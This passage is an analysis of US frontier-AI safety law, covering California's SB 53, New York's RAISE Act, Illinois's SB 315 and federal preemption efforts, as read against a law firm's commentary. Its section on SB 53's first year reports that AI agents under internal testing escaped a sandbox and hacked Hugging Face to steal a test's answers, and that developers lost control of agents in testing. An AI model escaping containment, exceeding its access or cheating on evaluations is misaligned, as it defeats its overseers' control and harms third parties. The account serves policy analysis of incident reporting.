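The rest of the statute is evidence against this reading. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and the framework must cover decisions to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", so internal use is the counterpart of release. The framework must also address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, which makes sense if the company is using the model in its work. The act has a separate term for updates, "substantially modified". The California Legislature's analysis refers to "models that developers use for internal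 purposes", which is the ordinary meaning. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page both repeat the statutory phrase without adding Covington's interpretation.

A laboratory might keep its strongest model unreleased and use it for months to write code and run experiments. On the ordinary reading of the act, the laboratory would include any assessment of catastrophic risk from that work in its summaries to Cal OES. On Covington's reading, it might report only when it modified the model, and the state could miss the risks of a system that no outsider can examine. Covington offered this reading tentatively, days after the signing, but a company that adopted it could have breached the act.

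### The federal route and other gaps

The post also overstates how much of the act a developer can satisfy by following federal rules. It describes a developer that follows federal requirements designated by Cal OES as "deemed in compliance" with the act's disclosure and reporting requirements. Under the statute, this applies only to the section on incident reporting, and only if the federal standards are at least as strict as California's. Morrison Foerster reads the statute the same way. California law would still require a company that followed the federal standards to publish its framework and transparency reports.

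McMurrough and colleagues also leave out the ban on materially false or misleading statements. Frontier developers may not make such statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about their compliance with their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban matters because an enforcer can test a company's public assurances against its internal records even when its framework is vague.

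Anthropic supported the bill and Meta called it "a positive step", but trade associations whose members include large technology companies asked Newsom to veto it. Lima-Strong quotes Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who objected that the act regulates how companies develop the technology and risks "squeezing out startups". The revenue threshold addresses much of the complaint about startups, because companies below it have to do little beyond producing a basic report, reporting incidents and treating whistleblowers fairly.

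### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to SB 1047 when legislators passed it in June 2025. According to the October post, it covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, required "appropriate safeguards" before release, and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had no whistleblower protections.

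Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new text as closely tracking California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Covington's comparison of the two states was accurate when the firm published it but is now badly out of date.

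Other firms have also struggled to keep up. In July 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gave New York's thresholds as $100 million in computing costs and 100 casualties, the figures in the June 2025 text. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly treats the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as nearly identical, at 50 people or $1 billion.

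Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, follows the same template but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor, who must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and any ways it has fallen short. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, as New York does. A federal standard can substitute for the Illinois rules only if it requires equally rigorous audits.

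The audit partly closes the gap Covington identified in California's act. A company can still write a weak framework, but an outside auditor will check whether the company followed it. The framework and audit duties don't begin until January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act.

Morrison Foerster's summary shows that California already requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees and monthly updates on each report. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless presents the same measures in Illinois as going further than California.

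### Two developers in three states

Suppose two companies each train a model with more than 10^26 operations and release it nationwide in 2028, when all three laws will be fully in force. One had $200 million in revenue in 2027, and the other had $2 billion. The table assumes that New York and Illinois keep California's distinction between basic and fuller transparency reports, as the shared template suggests.

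| State | Developer with $200 million in revenue | Developer with $2 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections | The same, plus a published framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular summaries on internal use to Cal OES and an anonymous reporting channel; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | The same, plus a published framework, summaries of risk assessments and a disclosure statement filed with the state; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
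| Illinois | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protections | The same, plus a published framework, summaries of risk assessments, an annual independent audit, a disclosure statement, a share of the state's costs and an anonymous reporting channel; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

If both companies discover a critical safety incident at noon on March 1, their reports will be due by noon on March 4 in New York and Illinois, and by March 16 in California. A company will probably write one report and send it to all three states by the earliest deadline. If someone's life is in imminent danger, California and Illinois allow only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

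The smaller company's models could be as capable as the larger company's, because the two have used similar amounts of computing power. The smaller company might have little revenue but billions of dollars from investors. It would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit unless it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue. New York's original test, based on what a model cost to train, would have been more likely to cover it.

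### The first year of SB 53

An early dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. In February 2026, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* described an allegation that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for cybersecurity without following the safety measures the framework prescribed for that level. OpenAI disagreed about what the framework meant. A report from a small website is weak evidence that OpenAI broke the law, but SB 53 makes this kind of argument over a framework's wording likely.

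In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Pho reported for Mission Local that around 700 AI agents joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed the hack, but at a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

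The statute makes his answer plausible. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody reported anything on that scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Escaping a sandbox might qualify if the models used deception to do it. The category excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, but this exception may not cover a test of hacking skill. Covington's post omits the exception. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the California, New York or Illinois definitions covered the breach.

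Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. He has a point about reporting, since SB 1047 counted a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested as a safety incident, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is much harder to know whether audits and shutdown plans would have prevented the escape. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

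*California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI. The office sued the company on November 16, alleging that OpenAI failed to stop its agents from hacking Hugging Face, deceived the public about this and similar incidents, and obstructed Bonta's investigation. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

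Smalley says the suit relies on California's general law against unfair and unlawful business practices. A breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under that law, so SB 53 could matter to the case even if Bonta seeks no penalty under it. No SB 53 penalty had been reported by early December.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well companies are complying with the reporting duties, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must begin publishing anonymised totals in 2027. By January 1, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which companies the act covers.

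Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators write stricter rules, but want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, co-wrote the report, so its favourable verdict is partly a judgement on his own work. Bonta is already seeking stricter rules. In early December, he and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and strengthen safeguards, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) described as enacting "speed limits".

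## What has Covington said about federal attempts to block state AI laws?

Congress could override the AI laws of Colorado, California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. Republican leaders have been trying to pass one since the spring of 2025. They first proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for several years, and later tried to override state laws as part of a national standard. None of these attempts has succeeded. Covington explained the first attempt in a July 2025 post on Inside Privacy, shortly after the Senate rejected it.

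### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill, and passed it 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, with an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties. That wording was broad enough to cover both Colorado's law on hiring software and a law on frontier models. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported that the ban would have stopped California from enforcing more than 20 laws it had enacted the year before.

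The ban's supporters put it in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53 senators. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about non-budgetary policy out of reconciliation bills. A plain ban on state laws neither spends nor raises money, so it was unlikely to stay in the bill.

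Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. Under his version, states had to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections. Covington reports that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that Cruz's version complied with the Byrd Rule.

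The post leaves out an important limit on that ruling. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian reopened her review in late June and allowed the condition to apply only to a new $500 million fund, not to the programme's existing $42 billion. Divided equally, the new fund comes to $10 million a state. California could have turned down its share and kept enforcing its AI laws, which the House's ban would not have allowed. Covington's phrase "additional" funding is accurate, but it does not show how much weaker the Senate's version had become.

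Even so, legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz then agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some state laws. Covington doesn't say which ones, but Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* lists laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. The exemption for images and likenesses mattered in Blackburn's home state of Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

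The agreement collapsed during the Senate's 27-hour voting session. Blackburn joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removal.

The lopsided vote against the moratorium is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) reports that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. Once the compromise had failed, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep the moratorium.

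### Two forecasts and the defence bill

Covington ended its July post by saying that Congress could consider similar legislation in another bill later that year, but that the strong bipartisan resistance cast doubt on future attempts. As evidence that Congress might try again, Covington quoted Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who had promised to keep working for preemption.

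Both forecasts proved correct. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that Republicans were again circulating preemption language. Trump had just declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. House leaders wanted to attach the language to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote down. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that Congress declined to include the language.

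Covington's first forecast was safe, since the firm said only that Congress "could" try again, and a committee chair had already promised to. The second was more useful to a company deciding whether to spend money on complying with state law. A company that stopped preparing in July 2025 because it expected Congress to block state laws would have made a mistake. But Covington considered only what Congress might do, and the next attempt came from the president.

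### What the executive order can do

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Covington says the order mainly directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to review those laws, and agencies to use federal funding to pressure states.

Commerce had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force, including laws that distorted an AI system's "truthful outputs", burdened interstate commerce or raised constitutional concerns. States with onerous laws could also lose access to BEAD money left over after broadband networks were built. This revived Cruz's idea and applied it to the larger pool of funding that the parliamentarian had kept him from using.

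By late May 2026 much of this work was behind schedule. Commerce's 90-day deadline for its review had passed on March 11, but K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described the review as stalled. It said the same of a policy statement due from the Federal Trade Commission and a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard. The Justice Department had moved faster, setting up the task force in January and intervening against Colorado's 2024 act in April.

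None of these steps can repeal a state law. The Constitution gives federal statutes priority over state law, but an executive order is an instruction from the president to his own officials. It can displace a state law only if Congress has given the president or an agency the power to do so. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal argument that doesn't depend on the order, such as equal protection or free speech. States can also challenge the funding conditions by arguing that Congress never attached them to the money.

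EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the order's direct legal effect, but an order can still influence states that need the money or don't want to pay for a lawsuit. It can also mislead companies. An employer that ignored a state's AI law because the president had denounced it would have no defence if the state's attorney general sued.

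### What the 2026 proposals would override

The order also directed White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. They published a framework of recommendations in March 2026, which Covington covered along with a draft bill from Blackburn. Covington later covered the House Democrats' GUARDRAILS Act and a draft of the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft on June 4. The table lists these proposals alongside the two versions of the 2025 moratorium.

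| Proposal | What it would override | What it would leave to the states |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI or automated decisions, for ten years | Criminal penalties; general laws that do not single out AI |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Similar laws, for five years, in states that wanted the new broadband money | Laws on children's online safety, images and likenesses, among others |
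| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development; undue burdens on lawful uses; penalties on developers for other people's crimes | General laws, such as those against fraud; zoning for data centres; a state's own use of AI |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models; most laws on digital replicas of people | General laws, including the right to sue for negligence |
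| GUARDRAILS Act, March 2026 | Nothing; it would repeal the executive order | Everything states can regulate now |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Most laws on how people and companies use AI |

The White House framework would most clearly block state laws on frontier AI. The framework, as reproduced in the National Law Review, calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. The framework's effect on Colorado's 2026 law is harder to predict. It would bar states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that is lawful without AI. An employer may lawfully rank job applicants by hand, and Colorado requires a notice and an explanation only when software influences the result. A company could call that requirement an undue burden, and Colorado could answer that posting a notice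 costs very little.

Blackburn's draft would preempt state law more narrowly and demand much more of companies. It would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and repeal Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. She had helped defeat the moratorium because it would have weakened state protections without replacing them with federal ones, which her draft would provide.

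The Great American AI Act draft was a trade between its two sponsors, Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan, who wanted stricter oversight of AI companies. The draft would impose federal duties on frontier developers and give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. In return, states would be unable to regulate model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the draft had taken effect on January 1, 2027, Illinois could not have enforced its independent audit requirement, which begins in 2028, until 2030.

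Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

On July 23, Obernolte then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among the original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits among the bill's requirements, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. These requirements closely resemble those in Illinois, so a developer preparing for Illinois's law would already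 be doing much of what the federal bill would require.

### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of a national rule argue that because a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* reported that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Analysts at the same event added that preemption becomes harder as more states pass laws.

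Supporters disagree about how much state AI law Congress should override. According to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out several options at a House hearing in September 2025. They included a general moratorium and preempting only certain kinds of law, such as those on frontier models and algorithmic bias. Obernolte argues for the narrower approach in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, promising developers "clear rules of the road" along with independent evaluation of their models.

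The argument that a patchwork of state AI laws justifies federal preemption has become weaker for frontier models, now that New York and Illinois follow California's template, but it is stronger for chatbots and automated decisions, where state laws differ more. Yet the draft Great American AI Act would mainly override state laws on frontier models.

Opponents of preemption object most strongly to removing state laws before Congress has written replacements. Critics of the 2025 moratorium told senators that nobody knew enough about AI to suspend regulation for a decade, and that a freeze would weaken protections for children, consumers and civil rights. The Institute for Law & AI describes the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". States can also correct their mistakes faster than Congress. Colorado replaced its 2024 act within two years, while Congress had not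 passed a general AI law.

This objection is much weaker against a bill that imposes real federal duties. If Congress required audits and incident reports at least as strict as Illinois's, most people in the other 49 states would gain protection. Congress might still leave its rules unchanged for many years while the technology advanced. A preemption clause that expires after three years reduces that risk, because states could legislate again if the federal rules were outdated.

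### Why Covington calls it an impasse

Covington calls the federal position an impasse, which the Senate's rules largely explain. Outside a budget bill, preemption needs 60 votes and therefore support from both parties. Many Republicans want to limit state regulation without adding much federal regulation, while many Democrats will accept preemption only in exchange for strong federal rules. The GUARDRAILS Act's sponsors want to protect the states' powers. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that overriding state laws will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

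Pressure on Congress grew in the autumn. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick path to a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

After the November midterms, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so a bare moratorium now has very little chance. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible. It would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Congress had still not enacted a preemption law in early December 2026, so companies still need to prepare for the laws that take effect in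 Colorado, New York and Illinois on January 1.

### Does Covington take a side?

In its July 2025 post, Covington reports on the fight without arguing for either outcome. The firm estimates the chances of another attempt but does not say whether Congress should make one. "Impasse" is likewise a judgement about a bill's chances of passing, not its merits.

The post is less balanced in the arguments it reports. It gives Blackburn's reasons for opposing Cruz's first version and counts the governors and attorneys general who agreed with her. It doesn't explain why Cruz or anyone else wanted a moratorium, and the one supporter it quotes, Guthrie, only promises to keep trying. A likely explanation is that Covington was writing for readers who wanted to know whether state laws would survive, and the opponents had just won. It was probably not favouring its clients, because many large technology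 companies wanted a single national rule and the post omits the case for it.

The post also doesn't say whether Covington lobbied on the moratorium for any client. Holly Fechner, who wrote the post with Shapanka and Samuel Klein, does represent companies before Congress.
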